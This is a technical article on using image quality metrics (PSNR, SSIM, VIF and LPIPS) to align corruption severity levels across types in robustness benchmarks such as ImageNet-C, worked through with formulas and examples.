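# Image quality metrics as a common scale for image corruption severity

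## What a common severity scale has to equalize

An image corruption is damage to a digital photograph, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. To test image-recognition systems, researchers take pictures whose contents they know, corrupt them in a controlled way, and count how many more mistakes a system makes. A set of test images made this way is called a robustness benchmark, and most such benchmarks grade the damage with a severity number, often from 1 to 5. These levels may not be comparable across types of corruption. A system that copes with fog at level 3 and fails under noise at level 3 looks weak against noise, but the noise may have been more severe than the fog.

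One remedy is to score how much each corrupted image differs from its original, and to use that score to align the severity levels of all corruption types. Whether this can work depends on the definition of "equally severe".

### ImageNet-C and its five levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which many later benchmarks reuse or adapt. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them with 15 corruption types in four groups:

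- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes in five severity levels, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning a system before the test. Every damaged version keeps the original label, so a photograph of a frog is still labeled a frog under heavy noise.

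Call the number that a benchmark's authors attached to a setting its native level. Behind each native level of ImageNet-C stand one or more parameters, which the code holds as hand-set lists of five values. The software library YAMLE carries an adapted copy of that code, with these values for images larger than 64 pixels:

| Corruption type | What the parameter sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
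| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | radius of the blur disk, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting of the encoder (lower is worse) | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Contrast | share of the original contrast that remains | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

These rows have no common unit. From level 1 to level 5, the variance of the noise (its standard deviation squared) grows about 23-fold, while the blur radius grows a little over threefold. A variance of 0.0324 can't be compared directly with a radius of six pixels, as equating the two level 3s would require. The parameters also affect images differently. Noise adds an error of roughly the same size to any photograph, apart from clipping at black and white. Blur removes fine detail, so a photograph of clear sky, which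 has little, changes less. The JPEG number sets how coarsely the encoder rounds and doesn't measure the resulting damage.

Even within one corruption type, the steps between severity levels are uneven. Fog has the same thickness setting, 2.5, at levels 3 and 4, and only its texture changes. The strength setting for elastic warping falls fortyfold from level 2 to level 3 because the smoothing also shrinks, and broad bends give way to small ripples. The settings also depend on image size. JPEG level 3 means quality 15 for a full-size photograph but 58 for a 32-pixel thumbnail.

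*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a severity of "3" may mean very different amounts of distortion within a single benchmark, and that two software packages can both offer "Gaussian blur" with levels that do not correspond. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on its own scale of low, middle and high severity. Averaged over nine models, glass blur at low severity lowered accuracy on one question set by 8.1 percentage points, while a brightness reduction at high severity lowered it by 1.6. Part of that gap may come from a real weakness of the models and part from how the levels were set, but the two cannot be separated without a common scale.

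### What dividing by AlexNet's errors corrects

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their types differ in difficulty. Their own example is that fog hides an object's class more often than a change in brightness does. They dealt with this in the scoring. For a classifier f and a corruption type c, write E(f, s, c) for the share of images that f gets wrong at level s. The corruption error is then

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

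usually in percent. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that serves here as a yardstick, so its own corruption error is 100 for every type. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. An earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, gives the reason for the division outright: it should make corruption errors comparable across types.

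Defocus blur and fog make a good test of that hope, because AlexNet finds them almost exactly equally hard. Its error, averaged over the five levels, is 82.0% under defocus blur and 81.9% under fog. The corruption errors of ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, are 75 and 66. Multiplying back gives ResNet-50's actual error rates:

- defocus blur: 0.75 × 82.0% ≈ 61.5%
- fog: 0.66 × 81.9% ≈ 54.1%

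So two types that tie for one network differ by more than seven points for another. If ResNet-50 had been the reference network, fog would have counted as clearly the easier type. ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images does not explain the gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, and the two types score 97 and 79 on it.

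The corruption error still supports the claim that ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet more under fog than under defocus blur. But it doesn't show that ResNet-50 handles fog better than an equal amount of blur, because the calculation doesn't measure the amount of either. It only divides error rates after the test, without changing the images.

There are two further reasons not to read it as a severity scale. First, each corruption type gets a single divisor for all five levels, so fog at level 3 and blur at level 3 may not be equally severe even for AlexNet. Second, Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that gets every image wrong. With that baseline, every divisor is the same, so the mCE is a plain average of error rates with no adjustment for difficulty.

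### Three things "equally severe" can mean

The simplest way to define equal damage to the images themselves is to require that the pixel values of two damaged pictures lie equally far from those of their originals. This distance is easy to compute and requires no assumptions about how people see images, but as a result it can count changes that matter little to them. For example, making a whole photograph a little lighter changes every pixel, though a viewer may hardly mind.

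Another answer is equal perceived quality, meaning that people judge the damaged pictures equally good or bad, usually while seeing them next to the originals. Engineers who design compression formats want this kind of equality.

The remaining answer is equal recognizability, meaning that people can still name the object equally often. Recognizability can differ from perceived quality. Coarse JPEG blocks make a photo of a fire engine look ugly, but the fire engine is still easy to recognize. A modest blur can look acceptable and still remove the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog, which ImageNet labels as separate classes.

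For a benchmark that keeps the original labels, recognizability matters most, because each label describes what a person would see in the clean photograph. Suppose that at some severity level people can still name the object in 95% of the foggy pictures but in only 60% of the noisy ones. A classifier as good as those people would have an error rate of 5% under fog and 40% under noise. It would appear 35 points weaker against noise, entirely because of pictures in which the object is no longer recognizable. Correct answers on such pictures are also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have guessed from the colour of the background.

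The label stays true of the scene even when people can no longer make out the frog, so for some uses a benchmark might reasonably reward a classifier that recovers it from traces too faint for human eyes. But the benchmark then can't rely on human recognition as evidence that the image still contains enough information to identify the frog, and someone has to show this by other means. Until they do, a high error rate could mean either that the classifier is poor or that the image no longer contains the answer.

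A model also can't substitute for people when setting a common scale. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) compared 15 people with several neural networks on blurred and noisy images. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise. Settings that make blur and noise equally hard for such a network would therefore tend to pair strong blur with mild noise, and people would do worse on the blurred images. The sample was small, though the subjects' results agreed fairly well with one another. This difference is enough reason to distinguish scales set by a model's errors from scales meant to keep objects equally recognizable to people.

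Benchmark builders already take recognizability into account, though only roughly. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) evaluates methods for removing a concept from a vision model's internal representation of an image. It uses ImageNet-C corruptions, drawn from a pool of 19 types, to produce exact pairs of clean and corrupted images. It excludes severity level 5 because the corruption often obscures the target object and makes classification impractical. CLIP, one of the models examined, also lost the most accuracy at level 5, so its largest apparent failures were on images where the object was often obscured.

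That instinct seems right, but they make the cut at the same native level for every type, which assumes that levels are equivalent across types. The parameters don't ensure this. Brightness at level 5 adds half the full range to each pixel's brightness value, which makes the image look washed out but probably leaves many objects recognizable. In some noisy images, the objects may already be impossible to name at level 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as running from "negligible to pulverizing", but the level numbers don't determine where a given type falls in that range.

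### What a metric would have to do

A full-reference metric is a formula or neural network that scores a damaged image by comparing it with the undamaged original. The original is always available in a synthetic benchmark, though it seldom exists in ordinary photography. Some of the best-known metrics of this kind are PSNR, which is based on squared pixel error; SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern; VIF, which estimates how much visual information survives; and LPIPS, which compares features inside a neural network.

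Using an image quality metric as a severity scale means corrupting N clean images with the same type and setting and averaging their scores, as Becker and colleagues do for each native level. Repeating this over many settings gives a severity curve, which plots the average score for one corruption type against its parameter. Matched levels are settings of different corruption types with the same average score. Whether they can be called equally severe depends on three tests.

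**Scores must rise steadily with damage.** If the curve flattens or reverses, several severity settings share one score, and the choice among them is arbitrary. PSNR, SSIM and VIF fall as damage increases, so one flips their sign or subtracts them from 1. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) reports a plateau for fog on ImageNet-C, and that PSNR separates the severity levels poorly for nearly every corruption type.

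*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a benchmark for drone search and rescue, checks this automatically. It assigns an image statistic to each corruption and requires the statistic's mean over 20 fixed test images to move in the declared direction from one severity to the next. Eight of its nine corruptions pass. Rain has no usable statistic because the added streaks raise the picture's edge strength while the blur behind them lowers it. The check covers only the mean, so the statistic may still move in the wrong direction for a single photograph.

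**The ranges must overlap across types.** Two corruption types can be matched only at scores that both reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that noise runs from 0.2 to 0.8 on some damage score and brightness from 0.05 to 0.3. Matched levels then exist only between 0.2 and 0.3, and five levels in that range would hardly differ. With 15 types, the shared range runs from the highest of the 15 minimum scores to the lowest of the 15 maximum scores, so one type with a low maximum can narrow or eliminate it. The builder can use stronger settings for that type, drop it, or accept a narrower scale for all types.

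**Equal scores must have equal effects.** This is the hardest test, and a scale can pass the other two and fail it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani illustrate this with two kinds of haze, a grey smoke and a brown dust. At the strongest severity, the two leave nearly the same overall contrast in the picture (0.0475 and 0.0489) and block a similar share of the light. Yet one person detector found 39.1% of the people through the smoke and only 5.8% through the dust. The dust has a different colour and spatial pattern and a coarse grain, and a single contrast figure doesn't capture these differences. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore don't use their statistic to compare one corruption with another.

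Their statistic is cruder than a full-reference metric because it is computed from the damaged image alone, and they measured the effect on a detector, not on people. The haze result therefore does not count against PSNR, SSIM, VIF or LPIPS, but it does show what a failure to equalize effect would look like, and that the score curves alone would never reveal it. The curves show whether scores rise steadily and overlap, but checking for equal effect requires outside evidence. Depending on what the builder means by "equally severe", that evidence is either people's ratings of matched images, for perceived quality, or how often people can still name what the images show, for recognizability.

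## Scoring corruptions with PSNR, SSIM and VIF

PSNR, SSIM and VIF are explicit formulas, so a benchmark builder can work out much of their behaviour on paper before corrupting any images. This is useful because each formula gives different relative weights to noise, blur and lost contrast. Pixel values below run from 0 for black to 1 for white, except where a range of 0 to 255 is given.

### PSNR and the size of the error

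Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the N pixel values of the original x and those of the damaged image y. PSNR expresses it in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value L:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² ÷ MSE)

A 10 dB drop in PSNR means the mean squared error (MSE) is ten times larger. An undamaged picture has an MSE of zero and therefore an infinite PSNR, so if a mild corruption leaves even one photograph unchanged, the average PSNR over the whole set is also infinite.

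Gaussian noise gives the simplest calculation. The ImageNet-C code, in the copy that YAMLE carries, adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Before clipping, the expected squared error is σ², so with L = 1 the score is −20 · log₁₀ σ:

| Native level | σ | PSNR before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 21.9 dB |
| 2 | 0.12 | 18.4 dB |
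| 3 | 0.18 | 14.9 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | 11.7 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | 8.4 dB |

Clipping pixel values to the valid range removes part of the error caused by noise. A black pixel can't get any darker, so about half of the noise has no effect on it. At level 5, clipping raises PSNR from 8.4 dB to about 10.0 dB for mid-grey pixels and 11.5 dB for black or white ones.

Adding 0.08 to every pixel instead makes every squared error 0.0064, so the PSNR is again 21.9 dB. PSNR ignores the sign and location of each error, so a slightly lighter photograph gets exactly the same score as a grainy one. At the highest severity, matching by PSNR can even mean rating a brightened image as more damaged than a noisy one. For a grey image with pixel values spread evenly from black to white, ImageNet-C's strongest brightening, which adds half the full range, scores about 7.8 dB after clipping, while its strongest Gaussian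 noise scores about 10.6 dB.

PSNR has a floor under blur and contrast reduction, but not under noise. Let v be the variance of the photograph's pixel values. Reducing the contrast to a fraction k of the original moves every pixel towards the mean and gives an MSE of (1 − k)²v. At k = 0 the picture is a uniform grey with nothing left to recognize, yet the MSE is only v. Gaussian blur cannot raise the MSE above v either. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, an illustrative but ordinary value, the floor is 14.0 dB. Noise at levels 4 and 5, the two strongest, falls below this floor, so no amount of blur or contrast reduction can match it for that photograph.

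Fog brightens an image and reduces its contrast. If a pale, even layer raises the mean by d and leaves a fraction k of the contrast, the MSE is d² + (1 − k)²v. With d = 0.3, k = 0.38 and the same photograph, the PSNR is 9.8 dB, and about 85% of the squared error comes from the brightening. The contrast loss, which hides the object, would give a PSNR of 18.1 dB by itself.

JPEG compression has no such simple formula. The encoder splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Weak patterns round to zero, which adds little squared error even where they made up the whole texture of a roof or a tree. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) show compressed pictures in which roof tiles and foliage have lost nearly all their detail in *Image Quality Assessment*, the paper that introduced SSIM. They note that the pixel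 errors there may be no larger than elsewhere.

### SSIM and the local pattern

Wang and colleagues started from the assumption that human vision is adapted to extract structure, so a quality score should compare patterns and not single pixels. SSIM works in small windows. In each one it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the original x and the damaged image y, and their covariance σxy, which measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together. Three terms follow:

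- brightness: l = (2μxμy + C₁) ÷ (μx² + μy² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σxσy + C₂) ÷ (σx² + σy² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σxy + C₃) ÷ (σxσy + C₃)

The constants keep the fractions stable where a window is dark or flat. The usual choice is C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2, where L is again the range of possible pixel values. Multiplying the three terms then gives

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] ÷ [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

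and the score of the whole picture is the average over all windows. It reaches 1 only for identical pictures and can fall below 0 where the damaged pattern runs opposite to the original.

Wang and colleagues damaged a photograph of a boat in five ways and adjusted each to an MSE of 210 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is a PSNR of 24.9 dB. The SSIM scores spread widely:

| Damage at 24.9 dB | SSIM |
|---|---|
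| Uniform brightness shift | 0.990 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.917 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.775 |
| Blur | 0.705 |
| JPEG compression | 0.695 |

So SSIM breaks the tie between a brightness shift and noise, and ranks them as most viewers would. However, its brightness term depends on relative change, and a fixed shift is relatively larger in the dark. Adding 0.08 to a mid-grey patch gives l = 0.99, while adding it to a patch with a mean of 0.05 gives 0.67. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the formula, gives an extreme case in which a black patch and one lighter by two grey levels out of 255 score about 0.62, though they look almost the same. It also reports a photograph with evenly spread noise that scores worst in its dark regions, where the noise is harder to see. Brightness and fog would therefore tend to score as more severe on a night scene than on a beach scene with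 identical settings.

Noise also lowers SSIM far more in smooth areas than in textured ones. In a flat patch, σx and σxy are both zero, and SSIM reduces to C₂ ÷ (σ² + C₂), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Even the mildest ImageNet-C noise, with σ = 0.08, lowers the score of such a patch to 0.12. In a patch of foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives a score of 0.93. Blur has the opposite effect, leaving clear sky at 1 and lowering the score of the foliage. The amount of blur that lowers SSIM as much as a given amount of noise therefore depends on how much of the photograph is sky, and settings that match on average over thousands of pictures can give very different scores on any one of them.

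### One SSIM score, unequal losses

Equal SSIM scores can hide differences between corruptions, as a single idealized patch shows. If we ignore the stabilizing constants and keep the mean fixed, then l = 1 and SSIM becomes 2σxy ÷ (σx² + σy²). The original pattern has variance 1, and we damage it in one of three ways.

Noise, blur and contrast loss can all give the same SSIM of 2/3. For an original patch with variance 1, adding noise of equal variance leaves the covariance at 1 and doubles the patch's variance, so SSIM = 2 ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3. A blur that removes half the variance by deleting some wave patterns completely and leaving the rest unchanged reduces both variance and covariance to 0.5, so SSIM = 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. Multiplying the contrast by k gives a covariance of k and a variance of k², so SSIM = 2k ÷ (1 + k²), which equals 2/3 at k ≈ 0.38.

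| Damage | SSIM | Contrast term | Structure term | Squared error ÷ signal variance | Exactly reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1 | no |
| Blur, half the variance gone | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.5 | no |
| Contrast cut to 38% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.38 | yes |

When two patches have equal means, their mean squared error (MSE) is σx² + σy² − 2σxy, an identity *Understanding SSIM* takes from Horé and Ziou. Substituting it gives SSIM = 1 − MSE ÷ (σx² + σy²), so SSIM depends on the squared error relative to the total variance of the two patches. Noise raises that total and blur lowers it, so a large error under noise can receive the same score as a small error under blur.

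Of the three patches, only the low-contrast one can be restored exactly, by multiplying it by 2.62, provided that the file has not rounded or clipped its values. Many different originals could have produced the same noisy or blurred patch, so no calculation can recover the right one. A classifier that normalizes contrast first would perform as well on the low-contrast patch as on the original.

The numbers in this example are close to real settings. ImageNet-C's contrast level 1 keeps 40% of the contrast, and the matching noise is as strong as the pattern itself. That is roughly noise level 1 in a patch with a standard deviation of 0.08, and between levels 3 and 4 in a patch with a standard deviation of 0.2. Reporting the structure term by itself would separate the contrast change from noise and blur, but it would not separate noise from blur, because those two have the same value for every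 term.

Multi-scale SSIM, or MS-SSIM, breaks the tie in an awkward direction. It computes the contrast and structure terms at five sizes of the picture, halving the width and height each time, and takes the brightness term only at the smallest size:

MS-SSIM = l₅^α · (c₁s₁)^β₁ · (c₂s₂)^β₂ · … · (c₅s₅)^β₅

Averaging four neighbouring pixels into one cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter, so noise fades at the smaller sizes. A blur that removes only fine detail also has little effect there. The contrast cut is the same at every size, and because the exponents β add up to 1, its score stays at 2/3. The patch with reduced contrast would now tend to get the worst score of the three damaged patches, although it is the only one that is fully recoverable.

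### VIF and the detail that gets through

VIF is based on information loss rather than error size. In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik model the image as a signal that passes through a distorting channel and then an imperfect eye. The calculation has five steps.

1. A wavelet transform separates the original into subbands, each of which holds detail of one size and orientation. The numbers in a subband, its coefficients, are large at edges and in texture and close to zero in flat areas.
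2. A statistical model of natural photographs treats each small block of coefficients C as random Gaussian detail with a local strength, estimated from the original. Call the resulting signal power P.
3. The model describes the damage in each neighbourhood as D = gC + V. The factor g weakens or strengthens the original detail, and V is added noise with variance σᵥ². A linear regression of the damaged coefficients on the original ones supplies both: g is the slope and σᵥ² the variance that the slope leaves unexplained.
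4. The observer adds noise too. A further random term with variance σₙ² stands for every limit of human vision, and it applies equally to the original and the damaged picture.
5. The information that survives follows from the ratio of signal to noise, summed over all places and subbands:

information in the original = ½ Σ log₂(1 + P ÷ σₙ²)

information in the damaged image = ½ Σ log₂(1 + g²P ÷ (σᵥ² + σₙ²))

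VIF is the information a viewer could extract from the damaged picture divided by the information they could extract from the original. If those amounts are 2.0 and 2.1 bits per pixel, VIF is 0.95. If the original instead yielded 5.0 bits per pixel, VIF would be 0.40.

In VIF's model, Gaussian noise raises the noise variance σᵥ². Blur pushes the gain g towards zero in the subbands with fine detail and changes the coarse ones less. Lost contrast sets g to the same value below 1 everywhere. Fog also lowers g, and its cloudy texture counts as noise. A uniform brightness shift of any size leaves the wavelet coefficients unchanged, so its VIF is exactly 1 before clipping. Strong brightening lowers VIF only by pushing light areas to pure white, which removes their detail.

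Applying the formula to the idealized patch separates the three changes that tied on SSIM. Suppose the patch's detail divides evenly between two subbands, the signal in each is 50 times as strong as the observer's noise, and the blur deletes one subband. VIF is then 0.17 for the added noise, 0.50 for the blur and 0.54 for the contrast cut. This order agrees with intuition, but the contrast cut loses almost half the score even though it is reversible, because the weakened pattern is less strong relative to the observer's noise. If the original pattern is ten times stronger relative to that noise, the score for the contrast cut rises to 0.69 and the score for the added noise falls to 0.11. How VIF weighs one corruption against another therefore depends partly on the noise assumed in the eye, σₙ², which Sheikh and Bovik tuned by hand.

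The published tests of VIF summed only the finest subbands. Blur destroys fine detail first, so the VIF score can drop sharply while a picture remains easy to make out.

VIF is a ratio that can exceed 1, which happens when g exceeds 1 and little noise is added. A contrast stretch lifts the original detail further above the observer's noise, so under the model a viewer can extract more information from it. In Sheikh and Bovik's example, a contrast stretch scores 1.10, a Gaussian blur 0.07 and JPEG compression 0.10, although all three have about the same MSE. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) convert VIF into a damage score called visual change (Δv), which equals 1 − VIF but is set to 0 when VIF exceeds 1. They point out that the same brightening can make objects easier to see in a dark picture and harder to see in a bright one. A severity scale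 needs some such cut-off, but it gives every enhancement a score of 0, including quite visible ones.

Step 3 limits where VIF applies, because the regression compares each coefficient with the original coefficient at the same place. If a corruption moves the content by a few pixels, fine detail no longer lines up, the fitted g drops towards zero, and the displaced detail counts as noise. The score then falls as though the detail had vanished. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which builds a benchmark on VIF, therefore restricts it to pixel-level corruption and leaves geometric changes to other metrics. In ImageNet-C, this rules out elastic warping. Frosted-glass blur, which the benchmark keeps, is a borderline case because the code swaps nearby pixels at random, but the swaps are short and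 the result resembles an ordinary blur.

PSNR and SSIM also handle displaced content poorly. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel changes the colour of every square. *Understanding SSIM* reports an SSIM of −0.996 between the original and shifted images, nearly the lowest possible score, although a viewer at normal distance may be unable to tell them apart.

VIF's distortion model also fits heavy JPEG compression less well. Sheikh and Bovik checked the model by estimating g and σᵥ² from a damaged picture, applying them to the original, and comparing the synthetic result with the real damage. For blur, white noise and moderate JPEG compression, the two versions looked about equally annoying. They did not for JPEG at very low file sizes, because the model represents damage as weakened detail and random noise, and blocks and false edges are neither. ImageNet-C's level 5 JPEG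 corruption uses a quality setting of 7, so its VIF scores deserve less trust than those for noise. The same caution seems right for snow and frost, which cover the picture with their own patterns.

VIF can also rise while a picture gets worse. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained small networks to alter pictures before JPEG compression to raise a chosen metric, and they raised VIF by up to 98%. VIF scored the altered picture higher in 76.3% of pairs, while human viewers preferred it in 1.3%. Ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise aren't optimized to raise VIF, so the result is no reason to reject VIF for them. But it is a reason to compute a second score as well, and Siniukov and colleagues found that PSNR and SSIM were the best at revealing the manipulation.

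### Settings that change an SSIM score

SSIM scores can differ between implementations. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran about a dozen public versions with their default settings on the same rated images. On one collection, the rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Four settings are worth stating in any report of severity scores.

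The data range L must match the pixel values. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the corruption code, takes pixel values from 0 to 255, so L should be 255. If someone divides the pixels by 255 but leaves L at 255, SSIM's constants dominate the formula and nearly every corruption scores close to 1. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 but L is 1, the constants become negligible, and noise of a single grey level on a flat patch scores 0.001 instead of 0.98. VIF's σₙ² should also be set for the pixel range. If it is far too large, it outweighs the added noise, and noisy images score as almost undamaged.

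The original SSIM design uses an 11 by 11 pixel window with Gaussian weights and a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. FFmpeg uses unweighted 8 by 8 windows and moves them four pixels at a time. Small windows give unstable estimates of variance, and large ones mix different regions, such as sky and foliage. In tests by Venkataramanan and colleagues, unweighted square windows did at least as well as Gaussian ones, so using the same window throughout matters more than which one is used. Some implementations skip the image border, while others pad the image with zeros or its own reflection.

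Many implementations of these metrics first convert the image to greyscale, with weights of about 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue. Images with plainly different colours can then score 0.99, so a change in saturation may barely affect the score. The conversion also reduces the measured severity of noise much more than that of blur or contrast loss. ImageNet-C adds separate noise to each colour channel, and the weighted average cancels part of it, which cuts the noise's standard deviation to 67% of its former value and raises PSNR by 3.5 dB. A benchmark builder who matches noise to blur in greyscale will therefore choose stronger noise than one who scores each channel separately and averages the results.

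**Image size.** The original recommendation for SSIM is to shrink any picture whose shorter side exceeds 256 pixels. Some versions do this automatically and others never do, which matters because shrinking averages out noise. One common rule rounds the reduction factor up, so a picture 510 pixels high shrinks by a factor of 2 and one 520 pixels high by a factor of 3. This rule leaves 224-pixel pictures unchanged, but MS-SSIM shrinks them to 14 pixels at its fifth scale, where an 11-pixel window fits in only 16 positions. A 32-pixel thumbnail would be 2 pixels wide at that scale, too small for the window.

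A synthetic picture exposes most of these mistakes. Fill it with mid-grey, add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to each colour channel, and score it against the clean grey. The flat-patch formula, C₂ ÷ (σ² + C₂), predicts these results:

| Setting | Expected SSIM |
|---|---|
| Correct range, channels scored separately, full size | 0.12 |
| Greyscale conversion first | 0.24 |
| Channels separate, 2 by 2 averaging first | 0.36 |
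| Pixels from 0 to 1, L = 255 | 1.00 |
| Pixels from 0 to 255, L = 1 | 0.00 |

Actual scores are slightly higher in the first three rows because the estimated variance fluctuates from window to window. The test can't detect a different window or border rule, so the builder has to check for those by scoring a few real image pairs with a trusted version and comparing the results.

MS-SSIM can also return "not a number". This happens when a structure term is negative, because a negative number raised to a fractional exponent has no real value. Heavy noise can produce negative terms, so dropping the failed images from the average would remove some of the most damaged ones and make the corruption look milder than it is.

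## Scoring corruptions with LPIPS and other learned distances

A learned distance uses a trained neural network, unlike PSNR, SSIM and VIF. It passes the original and the corrupted image through the network and measures the difference between the network's internal responses. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018).

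### How LPIPS turns features into a distance

LPIPS usually starts from AlexNet or VGG, two networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of maps, or channels. One channel may respond to edges at a certain angle, another to something like fur. The values of all channels at one position are the features of that position.

1. Pass the original x and the damaged image y through the network, and keep the features from five layers.
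2. At each position, divide the list of features by its length (the square root of the sum of squares), so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract the two lists, multiply each channel's difference by a weight w, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add the averages of the five layers.

With f for the normalized features, and H and W for the height and width of layer l, this is

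LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(y))‖²

where the inner sum runs over positions and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean more damage.

Step 2 strongly affects how LPIPS treats lost contrast. For example, a position might have three channels with features (4, 3, 0). In an idealized early layer, halving the image's contrast halves every feature. Noise might instead leave the first two features unchanged and activate the third.

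| Change | New features | Squared difference without step 2 | Squared difference with step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved | (2, 1.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0 |
| Noise | (4, 3, 2) | 4 | 0.14 |

The contrast cut is the larger change before normalization, but normalization reduces its score to 0. Real layers add constants to their responses, and some channels follow brightness or colour directly, so a real contrast cut scores above 0. Normalization should still lower its score relative to noise.

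### The human choices behind the weights

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments. They showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two damaged versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. Training used about 151,000 such triplets, with two answers each. A small extra network converted the two LPIPS distances into a predicted choice, and training adjusted the weights to make the predictions better match the answers. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 weights ended up at zero, including almost 80% of those in the first layer.

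The two versions of a patch could be distorted in different ways, so these judgments include comparisons across distortion types, which a common severity scale needs. The distortions covered lightness, colour, contrast and saturation changes, several kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, small shifts and warps, and JPEG compression. Zhang and colleagues also chained pairs of these and added the outputs of 96 small image-processing networks. They did not include fog, snow, frost or motion blur.

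On new image patches with ordinary distortions, LPIPS with AlexNet and fitted weights matched 73.9% of human answers, and the VGG version matched 76.0%. SSIM matched 60.3%, and people matched one another 80.8% of the time. AlexNet without fitted weights reached 70.6%, while a network with random, untrained features reached 60.5%. Most of the gain over SSIM therefore comes from training the network to recognize objects, and fitting weights to human choices adds less.

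These are judgments of similarity, though, and few can have depended on whether an object was still recognizable. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to focus people on low-level appearance rather than content.

### Fog, zoom and equivalent noise

Training a network to classify objects favours features that change little with lighting or haze, because a frog has the same label in sunshine, shade and mist. The LPIPS distance between a clear and a hazy image can therefore be small even when the haze is obvious. Fitting the LPIPS weights to human judgments could have corrected for this, but the training set included contrast and lightness changes but not haze.

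In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect on ImageNet-C. Their metric, PIM, is trained without object labels or quality ratings. It uses pairs of frames from 40,000 YouTube videos, taken a thirtieth of a second apart. The network learns to keep the information both frames share and discard the rest, such as sensor noise, on the hypothesis that human vision also favours information that persists over time.

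PIM, LPIPS and MS-SSIM have different units, so Bhardwaj and colleagues converted all scores into equivalent amounts of Gaussian noise. For each corruption type and severity level, they averaged a metric's scores over the corrupted images. They then added noise to the clean images at 40 strengths, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.60, and chose the strength whose average score was closest to that of the corruption. For example, if fog and noise with σ = 0.1 have the same average LPIPS score, the fog's equivalent noise under LPIPS is 0.1. As a check, they applied the method to ImageNet-C's own Gaussian noise and recovered its true strengths.

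Fog had a lower equivalent noise under LPIPS than under PIM or MS-SSIM, so a benchmark builder who used LPIPS to match fog to a given amount of noise would choose thicker fog than one who used PIM. Zoom had a much higher equivalent noise under MS-SSIM than under the other metrics, because MS-SSIM compares images position by position and enlarging an image shifts its contents. Bhardwaj and colleagues added this zoom, which is different from ImageNet-C's zoom blur.

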